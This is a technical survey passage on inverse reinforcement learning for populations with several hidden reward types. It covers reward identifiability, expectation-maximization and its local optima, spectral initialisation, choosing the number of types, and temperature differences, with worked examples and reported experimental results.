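The temperature adds another ambiguity. Doubling both the reward and the temperature doubles Q and V but leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer can learn only the ratio r/λ from behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in those units. If the temperature were 0.1 and the behaviour were the same, type A's advantage at the first decision would be 0.22 instead of 2.20. The observer can still compare the strength of different types' preferences if all types have the same temperature, but not if their temperatures may differ. With a shared temperature,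 type A's preference for yes at the first decision is about 1.6 times as strong as type B's preference for no.

Agents who maximise exactly reveal much less than soft-optimal agents, who show how much worse an action is by how often they take it. If an exact maximiser turns left, the observer learns that left is at least as good as right, but not how much better it is, so each choice gives an inequality instead of an equation. Besides the constant reward, which fits any policy, Cao and colleagues mention another trivial solution, which assigns 1 to the action observed in each state and 0 to any other.

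### Choosing a reward by convention

Economists usually settle the matter by fixing the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. If action a_s has reward zero in state s, the formula for compatible rewards becomes an equation for V alone:

V(s) = γ E[V(s') | s, a_s] − λ log π(a_s|s).

Kang shows that the equation has exactly one solution. Repeated substitution converges to that solution, as with the soft Bellman equation. The original formula then gives all the other rewards. In John Rust's model of bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine. *Efficient Inference* generalises the idea by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

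Kang stresses that the anchor does not restrict which policies the model can represent. The data therefore cannot show whether the anchor's reward is really zero, which matters once the environment changes.

Suppose agents on the modified route earn nothing more after the second decision, and nothing if they go elsewhere. At the second decision, one analyst sets the reward for "no" to zero, and another sets the reward for "yes" to zero. Both choices fit the observed policies perfectly. The route then changes so that everyone reaches the second decision, whatever they answer at the first.

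| | Analyst who sets no to zero | Analyst who sets yes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Type A's advantage of yes at the first decision | 1.04 | 2.04 |
| Type A's predicted share of yes after the change | 74% | 88% |
| Type B's advantage of yes at the first decision | −1.64 | −2.25 |
| Type B's predicted share of yes after the change | 16% | 10% |

At most one analyst can be right about type A. If there is good reason to think that an action, such as declining every offer and leaving, has no payoff, then setting its reward to zero is a factual claim, and the prediction is as good as that claim. Otherwise, the zero is only a convention for writing down the reward.

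Some conclusions hold under every convention. Shaping adds Φ(s_0) to an agent's total discounted reward whatever policy it follows, so all compatible rewards give the same difference in total reward between two policies in the same environment. *Efficient Inference* uses this to compare policies without choosing among the rewards, by treating the logarithm of the observed policy as the reward. All compatible rewards also imply the same behaviour if some actions become unavailable and the remaining actions keep their consequences. An observer could therefore predict how travellers would behave if the station closed its stairs, but not if it moved the stairs, because that would change the consequences of the travellers' actions.

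### A second environment

Observing agents with the same reward in another environment can determine V, which would otherwise be set by convention. Suppose type A says yes at the first decision with probability 0.9 on the modified route, and with probability 0.8 when both answers lead to the second decision. In the second case V cancels, so the advantage of saying yes is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The remaining 0.81 of the original 2.20 must come from where the answer leads. Dividing 0.81 by 0.72 gives D = 1.13.

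In general, the observer writes the formula for compatible rewards once for each environment and sets the two expressions equal:

λ log π_1(a|s) + V_1(s) − γ_1 E_1[V_1(s')] = λ log π_2(a|s) + V_2(s) − γ_2 E_2[V_2(s')].

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the environments. With S states and A actions, this gives SA linear equations for 2S unknown values. Adding suitable constants to V_1 and V_2 doesn't affect the equations, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that if all solutions differ only by such constants, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Otherwise, rewards that differ by more than a constant can fit both policies.

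One experiment used a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. Given the exact policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, a program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When the program was also given the policy of an agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

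Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a rank test. The coefficients of V_1 and V_2 form a matrix with SA rows and 2S columns, and the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2S − 1. The same test works for more than two environments. On a grid of 100 cells where moves sometimes went astray, observing agents at two different levels of randomness was enough.

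Two discount factors in the same environment also pass the test if actions differ enough in where they lead. An agent with a discount factor of zero cares only about immediate rewards, so its choices reveal the difference in reward between any two actions in the same state. A more patient agent's choices then show how it values the states those actions lead to. More precisely, for every non-constant function of the state, there must be some state where two actions lead to different average values of that function at the next step.

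### Things that agents cannot influence

The condition fails for anything the agents' actions do not affect. A traveller may hate rain, but no choice of platform changes the weather, so the dislike never shows in the traveller's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves independently of the actions and of everything else, no number of environments is enough to determine the full reward.

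A less obvious case is a grid on which every move goes to a neighbouring cell. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move leads to a cell of the other colour, so agents cannot choose the colour of their next cell. Adding 1 to the reward on black cells and subtracting 1/γ on white cells therefore does not change their behaviour. If agents can sometimes stay where they are, the colour no longer has to change at every step, and the ambiguity may disappear.

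The observer may not need the missing part of the reward to predict behaviour. For example, a reward for rain itself does not affect what a traveller does. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for whether every reward that fits the observed environments also predicts the correct behaviour in a new one. The new environment passes if the observer would learn nothing more about the reward by watching an agent there. In a grid where wind pushed the agents, observing them under four wind distributions was enough to predict their behaviour under others, although the reward remained undetermined.

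### Deadlines, features and simple rewards

A finite horizon can help identify a reward, as a second environment can. At the last step an agent considers only immediate rewards, while earlier it also considers where its actions lead. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) collects the equations for all time steps in one matrix and calculates which changes to the reward leave the policy unchanged at every step. If the only such change is adding a constant, the policy determines the reward up to that constant. The calculation takes polynomial time. On a grid of 25 cells with a horizon of 15 steps, one agent's policy determined the reward, but not once the agent could no longer stay in the same cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move then changes the colour, so adding a constant to the reward of all the black cells leaves the policy unchanged.

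Deadlines, however, make the mixture harder to separate. A policy that changes as the deadline approaches depends on both the state and the time. A trajectory can visit each combination of the two at most once, so the observer loses the repeated visits that help distinguish the types.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features rules out most of the rewards that fit the policy. One policy then determines the weights unless some combination of the features is a potential shaping. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, well short of the 799 needed to determine an arbitrary reward. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the two environments determined all three weights exactly,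 though this result depends on having the right features.

Another option is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study rewards that may change over time, which leaves a free number for every state at every time step. They look for a reward that fits the policy and changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the final time step, extending each interval for as long as one fixed reward fits the policy, then starting another. They prove that this gives the minimum number of changes.

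If the features are unknown, they look for rewards that need as few features as possible, which amounts to minimising the rank of a matrix with one column for each time step's reward. Rank is hard to minimise, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. When they added barriers to an open grid, the rewards learned on the open grid predicted behaviour almost as well as the true reward.

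These methods are harder to use when policies are estimated from trajectories rather than known exactly. In a test with five changes of reward, the algorithm that looks for the fewest changes found all five from eight million trajectories, but only 3.5 on average from one million and 1.1 from 200,000. Preferring simplicity also assumes that the agents' motives are simple, and can lead to the wrong reward if they are complicated.

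### Matching types across environments

The second environment is harder to use when the population is mixed. In the first environment, agents whose rewards differ only by potential shaping have the same policy, so they count as one type. If the transition probabilities change, the shaping may no longer cancel. A population that appeared to have two types, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, may then appear to have three, because the first type has split into two with weights 0.35 and 0.25.

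The observer also has to know which policies to compare. Rolland and colleagues assume that the experts share a reward. With K hidden types, each environment gives an unordered list of K policies, so there are K! ways to pair the lists from two environments, or 120 for five types.

The problem disappears if the observer can follow each agent from one environment to the other. The observer can then join each agent's two trajectories into one longer record. Dividing out both environments gives a mixture of product distributions in which each type has a policy for each environment. This also separates agents who act alike in one environment but not in the other.

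If the observer can't follow individual agents from one environment to the other, they can still match types by their mixing weights, as long as both records sample the same population. The type with weight 0.6 in one environment is the type with weight 0.6 in the other. This fails for types with equal weights, and it is unreliable for types whose weights differ by less than the estimation error.

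The records contain no other direct link, but the model of behaviour can rule out some pairings. The two environments give SA equations for 2S unknowns, so a wrong pairing often has no solution. In the running example, changing the route to the second decision does not affect anything that follows it. Type A should therefore say yes there with probability 0.8 in both environments and type B with probability 0.3, which identifies the two types.

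Suppose that the types act alike at the second decision and have equal weights. On the modified route, their probabilities of saying yes at the first decision are 0.9 and 0.2. When both answers lead to the second decision, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. If 0.9 and 0.8 belong to the same type, that type likes saying yes (an advantage of 1.39) and wants to reach the second decision (D = 1.13). If 0.2 and 0.8 belong to the same type, that type likes saying yes just as much but strongly wants to avoid the second decision (D = −3.85). In both cases the other type also has a consistent reward, so the data fit both pairings equally well.

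Ruling out pairings also requires the model to be right. If agents are not soft-optimal, even the correct pairing may have no solution, and with estimated policies almost no pairing fits exactly. The observer then has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

### How errors in the policy become errors in the reward

In practice, we have only an estimate of the policy, and the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If p is the probability of yes, a small error e in p changes the estimated advantage by about λe/(p(1−p)). The table shows how much an error of 0.01 changes the estimated advantage at temperature λ = 1.

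| True probability of yes | True advantage | Estimate if p is 0.01 too low | Estimate if p is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.89 | infinite |

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay give a general bound on the error in the logarithm of an estimated action probability. If the true probability is at least α and the estimate is within ε of it, with ε smaller than α, the error is at most ε/(α − ε). Combined with their bound on ε, this guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 22,000 visits to the state if α = 0.1, or 2.2 million if α = 0.01. The guarantee is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 3,500 and 38,000 visits. All these figures require the observer to know which visits belong to which type.

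Mislabelled trajectories cause errors that more data do not remove. Suppose a type says no 1% of the time, but 2% of the trajectories in its group come from another type that says no 80% of the time. The group's rate of no answers is then 2.6%, and the estimated advantage of yes falls from 4.60 to 3.63. Spectral methods can also return a negative probability. If the observer replaces it with 0.001, the estimated advantage is 6.9, which depends entirely on the choice of replacement.

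Recovering V can magnify the errors again. With an anchor action, an error of at most η in every log-probability can produce an error of up to λη/(1−γ) in V and 2λη/(1−γ) in the reward. For γ = 0.9, the bound on the reward error is 20λη. Choosing an anchor that agents take often in every state helps, because its log-probability is easier to estimate.

With two environments, the size of the error depends on how different they are. In the example where type A's probability of yes fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the observer divided the difference in log-odds by 0.72 to find D. If the second route instead led to the second decision with probability 0.85 after yes and 0.15 after no, the divisor would be 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.09, and an error of 0.1 in the log-odds would become an error of 1.1 in D.

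For larger problems, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the largest singular value of the equations' matrix by the second smallest, since the smallest is always zero. If the ratio is large, small errors in the policies can lead to large errors in the reward. Errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank test misleading. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2A) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each action's transition matrix.

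## How do likelihood methods fit several rewards directly?

Moment methods and sorting both recover the policies or the labels first and turn to the rewards afterwards. Most published methods for several rewards fit everything at once. They write the probability of the recorded trajectories as a function of the K rewards and the mixing weights, and then search for the values that make this probability as large as possible. For N trajectories, the logarithm of that probability is

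ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_k w_k Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t) + constant,

where i runs over the trajectories and π_k is now the soft-optimal policy for the reward r_k. The constant contains the environment's factors, which depend on neither the rewards nor the weights. The transition probabilities still matter, because computing π_k from r_k means solving the soft Bellman equation.

Writing each policy as a function of its reward greatly reduces the number of unknowns. With 25 states, nine actions and five types, unrestricted policies and type weights have 1,004 free parameters. If each reward is a weighted sum of three known features, there are only 19.

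### Expectation-maximization

The sum inside the logarithm prevents ℓ from splitting into K separate IRL problems, as it would with labelled trajectories. Expectation-maximization (EM) gets round the difficulty by alternating between guessing the types and fitting the rewards. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues were the first to apply it to rewards. Each round has two steps:

1. The E-step computes z_ik, type k's responsibility for trajectory i, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives the type under the current guess.
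2. The M-step sets each weight w_k to the average of z_ik over the trajectories. It then chooses each reward r_k to maximise Σ_i z_ik Σ_t log π_k(a_t|s_t).

The second half of the M-step is an ordinary IRL problem in which trajectory i has weight z_ik. Any IRL algorithm that accepts weighted data can solve it.

In the running example, suppose the first guess is two equally common types, one that says yes with probability 0.7 at every decision and one that says yes with probability 0.4. The first type has responsibility 0.84 for an agent that says yes three times and 0.11 for an agent that always says no. After one round with exact data, the first type says yes with probabilities 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73 at the three decisions, and the second with probabilities 0.41, 0.40 and 0.40. At a temperature of 1, the first type's reward advantages of yes are 1.36, 1.21 and 1.01. The true values for type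 A are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the estimates are now in the correct order. The average log-likelihood per agent has risen from −1.985 to −1.953, and the highest possible value is −1.929.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so for any non-negative numbers z_k that sum to 1,

log Σ_k w_k P_k(τ) ≥ Σ_k z_k log(w_k P_k(τ)/z_k),

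where P_k(τ) is the product of type k's action probabilities. The two sides are equal when the z_k are the responsibilities. The E-step therefore makes the lower bound touch the likelihood at the current guess. The M-step then raises the bound, and the likelihood has to rise at least as much because it lies above the bound everywhere.

For the argument to hold, the M-step only has to improve the bound, so it doesn't have to solve each IRL problem completely. This saves computation, because every trial value of a reward requires solving the decision problem again.

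Many of these methods use a model of whole trajectories instead of soft-optimal choices. It gives a trajectory the probability

p(τ|θ) = q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ),

where q(τ) is the environment's part, φ(τ) is the trajectory's total of each reward feature, θ holds the feature weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The M-step then has a simple meaning. It looks for weights under which the expected feature totals equal the responsibility-weighted average of the observed ones. Arora and colleagues prefer this model because, when actions have separate probabilities at each step, a path's probability also depends on how many branching points it passes.

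The two models agree when the environment is deterministic, but when it is random, luck also counts as evidence about the agent under the trajectory model. For example, a traveller whose train happens to be early has a high total for speed, so they look more like someone who values speed. The soft-optimal model uses only the traveller's own choices as evidence.

### How EM gets stuck

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can still stop short of the maximum. The simplest failure occurs when all the types start with the same reward. Every responsibility then equals the type's weight, and every IRL problem has the same solution. EM therefore returns the pooled policy for all K types, however long it runs, so the starting rewards have to differ.

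EM can also get stuck when the starting rewards differ. Suppose a station has three exits and three equally common types of traveller, each of which leaves by its own exit practically every day. Each traveller is recorded for ten days. EM starts with three guessed types, P, Q and R. P and Q always use exit 1 and have weight 1/6 each, while R uses exits 2 and 3 equally often and has weight 2/3. Anyone who uses exit 2 or exit 3 has probability zero under P and Q, so EM assigns all of these travellers to R. As a group they use the two exits equally often, so the M-step leaves R unchanged, and the other guesses also stay the same.

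A small change to the starting guess does not help. If P's daily probability of exit 2 starts at 10%, ten days of exit 2 have probability 10^−10 under P and about 10^−3 under R. The method therefore assigns almost none of those travellers to P, and after one round P's daily probability of exit 2 falls to about one in ten million. P moves toward the missing type only if it starts much closer to it. If the daily probability starts at 40%, one round raises it to 81%.

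Longer records make the types easier to identify, but they also make the trap harder to escape. With two days of data per traveller instead of ten, a starting value of 10% would fall only to about 2% in the first round.

The suboptimal local maxima come from the mixture, not from IRL itself. For the trajectory model with known features, the log-likelihood of a single type is concave in θ, so any local maximum is also a global one.

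The usual defence is to run EM from several random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood. That would work at the station, where the trapped solution gives a typical record from exit 2 a probability of about 0.0007 and the true solution gives it 1/3. It works less well when inferior solutions fit the data almost as well as good ones, which *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) found to be common in its experiments.

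### The first experiments

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues designed an IRL algorithm for the M-step that uses gradient ascent on the weighted likelihood. It replaces the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation with an average of the action values, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action. They note that iterating this version may not converge over an infinite horizon, a problem the soft Bellman equation does not have.

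For the simulated motorway with four driving styles, EM ran for ten rounds with K = 6, using each of seven IRL algorithms in the M-step. The two that maximise a likelihood gave the best results. To act on behalf of a new driver, the learner averaged the groups' rewards, weighted by the probability that the driver belonged to each group, and followed the best policy for that average. This is the right choice under uncertainty because a policy's value is linear in the reward.

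Choi and Kim tested the same EM method on another simulated road with three drivers. Two liked to go fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right. The third drove slowly and aimed for other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten data sets. "Value lost" is how much worse a driver would do, by its own true reward, if it followed the best policy for the learned reward.

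| Method | Value lost | Groups found | Value lost on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate IRL for each trajectory | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM with K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM with K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Choi and Kim's method, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of types, usually because it merged two of the drivers. Extra types made this less likely, because one of them could start near the driver that the others had missed. Still, treating each trajectory separately worked better than EM, so the harm from a poor local optimum can outweigh the benefit of pooling data.

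### Starting from clusters

Snoswell and colleagues address the problem by choosing a better starting point. Their method, LiMIIRL, computes each trajectory's feature totals and groups similar totals with a clustering algorithm such as K-means. The group sizes give the starting weights. For the starting rewards, the method either runs IRL on each group or uses the group's average feature totals as the feature weights. EM then runs from these starting values.

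They tested it on random grids with three kinds of terrain, such as water, dirt and grass. Each type of agent crosses the grid to a goal and strongly prefers one kind of terrain. The table gives averages over 100 grids, with 100 trajectories from each for learning and 100 for testing. Label error runs from 0 for perfect grouping to about 1 for random grouping. To calculate the value lost, they matched the learned rewards to the true ones in the way that minimized the total loss, splitting a reward's weight across several matches where necessary.

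| Start | Rounds of EM | Seconds | Negative log-likelihood on test data | Label error | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL on each cluster | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Average features of each cluster | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels, no EM | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Starting from clusters worked as well as knowing the labels. Random starts lost almost twice as much value, but their likelihood was within the margin of error of the others, so comparing likelihoods alone would have given little reason to reject them.

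Snoswell and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the start that uses average features, but it assumes that the clustering is already nearly right. The clusters must be well separated, and at most a share δ of the trajectories in each cluster can be misplaced. The theorem then bounds how much the next round of EM can change the responsibilities, and the bound falls towards 2δ as the clusters move apart. A small change shows that EM has nearly converged, but it doesn't show that the start is good, because EM would also change little in the trap at the station.

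They then applied the method to taxi journeys in Porto, using a network of 292,604 road segments as states and 24 reward features. A preliminary clustering suggested about three types of driver. When EM started from rewards learned by IRL on each cluster, it took an average of 1.2 rounds and 68 minutes, compared with 3.3 rounds and 198 minutes from random starts. Starting from the average features took 243 minutes, longer than a random start, which they attribute to poorly separated clusters. All three starting methods reached similar likelihoods. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits. The drivers' true rewards are unknown, so the experiment shows that the method can handle data from a real city, but it doesn't show that the learned rewards are correct.

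### Choosing the number of types

Maximizing the likelihood alone cannot determine K, because adding a type never lowers the maximum. Every method for choosing K must therefore penalize extra types in some way.

The Bayesian information criterion subtracts a penalty of (p/2) log N from the maximum log-likelihood, where p is the number of free parameters and N is the number of agents. In the running example, one type has three reward advantages, while two types have six advantages and one free weight. The second type raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.088 per agent and adds 2 log N to the penalty, so the criterion should select two types once there are a little over 100 agents. If two equally common types turn left with probabilities 0.711 and 0.690 at three forks, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 90 million agents. With fewer agents, the criterion selects one type,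 which is best read as the number of types the data can support.

Held-out likelihood penalizes extra types indirectly. The observer fits the model to some of the agents, measures how well it predicts the others, and stops adding types when the predictions stop improving. Snoswell and colleagues recommend both this and the information criterion, but they don't test either as a way to choose K. One of their experiments, which had three true types, suggests caution. The label error was lowest at K = 3, but they report that the negative log-likelihood generally rose with K, which would favour fewer than three types.

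A Bayesian prior can treat K as one of the unknowns. Choi and Kim use a Dirichlet process, under which a trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, and starts a new group with probability

α / (N − 1 + α).

The number α controls how readily new groups form. With α = 1, the prior mean is 3.1 groups for 12 trajectories and 9.8 for 10,000. This mean grows with the number of trajectories even if the true K is fixed, so very small groups in a large data set may be spurious.

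Their algorithm samples randomly from the posterior distribution instead of searching for a maximum. For each trajectory, it proposes a group according to the prior, and if the group is new, it draws a new reward. It always accepts the proposal if the trajectory is more likely under the new reward than the old one. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old. It then moves each group's reward a small step up the gradient of the posterior, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects that move too. The randomness allows the algorithm to escape local maxima, and no step requires solving a full IRL problem. It converged much faster than EM on a small grid.

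They also recorded four people playing a *Mario* game, three times each. One was good at everything, one collected coins, one killed enemies, and one ignored both and ran for the finish. The algorithm put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and split the enemy killer's games into two groups, giving five groups in all. EM mixed up several players with both K = 4 and K = 8, even after 100 restarts.

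*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combined the same prior with neural networks, so that rewards no longer had to be weighted sums of known features. One network turns the raw description of a state into features that all types share, and a small extra part for each type turns those features into a reward. After the E-step, the paper's better-performing algorithm uses the responsibilities as probabilities to draw one type, possibly a new one, for each trajectory. On simulated grids, the method lost less value than either EM or Choi and Kim's method, especially where the true rewards were not linear in the features. Fixing K at 2 or 5 made the results worse when the true number differed. The loss was lowest with α between 0.5 and 1. Smaller values produced fewer types and larger values produced more.

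Arora and colleagues discourage extra types with a penalty on the entropy of the mixing weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67. Splitting the larger type into two identical halves would raise the entropy to 1.09 without improving the fit. However, merging two real types into one also lowers the penalty. On the onion-sorting task, the method found the correct two types in most runs but only one type in a few.

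They then had a simulated robot arm use the learned rewards to sort 24 onions, 12 of which were blemished. The expert removed four blemished onions and no good ones when it picked up and inspected onions. The robot removed three blemished onions with Arora and colleagues' rewards, two with those from Choi and Kim's method, and three, plus one good onion, with those from EM. Differences of one or two onions are weak evidence, although the new method also had the lowest loss of value in simulation. It still learned too low a weight for one feature, and the robot sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly.

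Choosing K slightly too large is usually safer than choosing it too small. On the small grid with puddles, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set K = 5 for two experts, and EM returned two distinct policies and three copies. An observer can merge copies afterwards by comparing policies and adding their weights, but can't tell from a reward that blends two types how to separate them.

### When the environment is unknown

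All these methods need a way to calculate how an agent with a given reward would behave. For a robot with continuous movements and unknown physics, neither Z(θ) nor the responsibilities are easy to compute. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) recasts the problem as a mixture of logistic regressions, in which Z is another parameter to learn. A separate neural network estimates the responsibilities directly from the data.

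Bighashdel and colleagues were particularly interested in types whose behaviour overlaps. For example, three drivers with different destinations may share a road until the first exit. In the formula for the responsibilities, the shared stretch contributes the same factor for each type, so it cancels. Earlier model-free methods such as InfoGAIL instead train a network to guess the type from the behaviour, and reward the learner for making this guess easy. Bighashdel and colleagues show that these methods give a lower reward to actions that several types share, even when the learner imitates them perfectly. In simulations with robots and a driver, their clustering method did better than these methods, especially when the types overlapped more.

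### One reward for each agent

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) extend likelihood methods to large numbers of agents, each with its own reward. They arrange the agents' policies in a matrix, with a row for each agent and a column for each action in each state. Each entry is the logarithm of the action's probability relative to that of a reference action. They assume that this matrix has a low rank k, so every row is a weighted sum of k basic patterns.

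Their theory fits the matrix by maximising the likelihood minus a penalty on the sum of the matrix's singular values. This objective is concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum. When n is large, the error in the fitted matrix is at most proportional to √(k log(N + SA)/n), where N is the number of agents, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of recorded decisions. The error is larger if the data cover the basic patterns poorly. An agent can skip a state as long as the agents who do visit it differ enough to reveal all the patterns there.

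Turning the policies into rewards still requires a convention, such as an anchor action. Once the convention is fixed, the calculation is almost linear in the matrix entries. Their program treats it as exactly linear, so it solves k problems instead of one per agent, but the guarantee does not cover this approximation.

They compared the method with separate IRL for each agent and with a four-cluster version of the multi-type approach. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that the agent never visited but other agents did. There were 128 agents with 500 recorded decisions each.

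| Simulation | Low-rank method | Separate IRL | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The low-rank method was also 4 to 13 times faster than separate IRL. The comparison with clusters is less informative, because each agent's preferences were a random combination of four dimensions, so the agents did not form four types that clustering could find. All the data were simulated, and Tran and colleagues say the method still needs to be tested on real behaviour.

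A population of K types satisfies the low-rank assumption because its matrix has at most K different rows. An observer with a long record from each agent could therefore fit the matrix first, then group similar rows to find the types and their weights. With only three decisions per agent, as in the running example, the estimated rows would be far too uncertain to group, even though the mixture is identifiable.

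### Likelihood compared with moments

The two approaches give the same answer in the running example but differ in larger problems. With two types and three decisions, the example has seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, so if the moment equations have a valid solution, it fits the data perfectly and also maximises the likelihood.

Likelihood methods handle states that agents do not reach much better than moment methods do. If an agent never reaches the second decision, its likelihood term has no factor for that decision. Moment methods must correct for the missing agents, which adds noise, and they lose forbidden combinations altogether. When only one agent in 512 reaches all nine decisions that identification requires, the other 511 still contribute to the likelihood.

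A model of rewards also connects an agent's behavior in different states. An agent's choice at one junction is evidence about where it wants to go, and therefore about what it would do at junctions it never visited. A moment method, by contrast, treats the probabilities at different states as unrelated.

This advantage depends on the model being right. If the features leave out something that agents care about, EM may compensate by splitting the population into types that do not correspond to real groups. Moment methods assume only that each type has a fixed policy, so they would work equally well if the agents had no rewards. They also provide a way to check K without fitting rewards, since the rank of a moment matrix gives a lower bound on K.

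Neither approach can recover what the data do not determine, such as the number of types in the branching maze. When several rewards differ only by potential shaping, the one EM returns depends on its starting point and on the features.

The main weakness of EM is that it has no general guarantee of reaching the global maximum. Spectral methods have no starting point to get wrong in this sense, and with enough data they come close to the true policies. But their estimates are noisy and use only part of the record. It therefore makes sense to use them together:

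1. Choose lists of states that many agents pass through, and estimate the policies and weights there with a spectral method.
2. Replace negative or very small probabilities with a small positive number and rescale.
3. Compute the responsibilities from these policies by Bayes' rule, using only decisions in the states that the estimate covers.
4. Solve the K weighted IRL problems. The resulting rewards supply policies for the remaining states.
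5. Continue with ordinary rounds of EM on the full record.

Computing the first responsibilities requires only policies, so the observer can start EM without choosing among the rewards that fit those policies. At the station with three exits, the table for three days has entries of 1/3 where the exit is the same on all three days and zeros everywhere else. Jennrich's algorithm recovers the three types from this table immediately, and EM never comes near the trap.

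Kausik and colleagues got better results by starting EM from spectral clusters than from random points. When EM is used to learn rewards, the spectral guarantee covers only the starting policies. If the features are adequate, the first M-step should give nearly correct rewards, and the likelihood cannot fall after that. When the policies are nearly dependent or there are too few trajectories, the spectral estimate may be poor, and clustering by features may be a better start.

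## What if agents differ in more than their rewards, or change goals midway?

Most of the methods so far assume that all agents have the same temperature and discount factor, and that each agent keeps one reward for its whole trajectory. Real agents often violate these assumptions. Some violations only change the scale of the recovered rewards, while others produce rewards that no agent has.

### Caring less or choosing more randomly

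Suppose every agent has type A's reward from the running example, but half of them act at temperature 1 and half at temperature 2. The first half say yes with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second half with probabilities 0.75, 0.67 and 0.60. The data contain two policies, so any method that separates policies will report two types.

If the observer sets the temperature to 1 for everyone, the recovered advantages of yes are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 for one type and half that, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.42, for the other. Behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so when two groups share a reward but differ in temperature, their recovered rewards are always multiples of each other, apart from potential shaping. The policies and mixing weights are correct, and the observer's only mistake is to count one reward twice.

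If the second group's learned reward is half the first group's, an observer can merge the two rewards, but cannot tell from the data whether the second group chooses more randomly or cares half as much.

### Crossing rewards with temperatures

Zhu and colleagues build this kind of variation into their model, TRAIL-IRL, which has K rewards and H temperatures that can occur in any combination. Each agent draws one of the KH combinations, with probability w_kh, and keeps it for the whole trajectory. Two storks can then have the same reward but pursue it with different consistency, or have different rewards and be equally consistent.

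Zhu and colleagues impose two conditions to divide a policy into a reward and a temperature. The average reward over actions must be zero in each state, which removes potential shaping. The average squared reward over all states and actions must be 1, which fixes the scale. They prove that, under these conditions, every policy that is not completely random corresponds to exactly one reward and one temperature.

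In the running example, with equal weight on the three decisions, the rule gives type A a temperature of 1.27 and type B 2.07. Earlier, both types had temperature 1 and type A had the stronger preferences. The rule keeps the policies the same but moves the difference in strength from the rewards to the temperatures.

The result also depends on how much weight each state gets in the average. With equal weights, type B's temperature is 1.63 times type A's. If only the third decision counted, the ratio would be 2.09. This problem doesn't arise when comparing agents with the same reward, because the weights affect both temperatures in the same way. For agents with different rewards, "equally consistent" is undefined until someone chooses the weights. Changing the weights can turn a population with two shared temperatures into one with four, two for each reward.

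### How long must the trajectories be?

Zhu and colleagues prove that the exact distribution of trajectories of length

T ≥ 2KH|S| − 1

determines the rewards, temperatures and mixing weights, where |S| is the number of states. The observer must know the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the starting distribution and the features that make up the rewards. The K rewards must all differ, as must the H temperatures, and every combination must have a positive weight. Agents must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out the branching maze. If the observer knows only that KH is at most R, a length of 2R|S| − 1 determines K and H as well.

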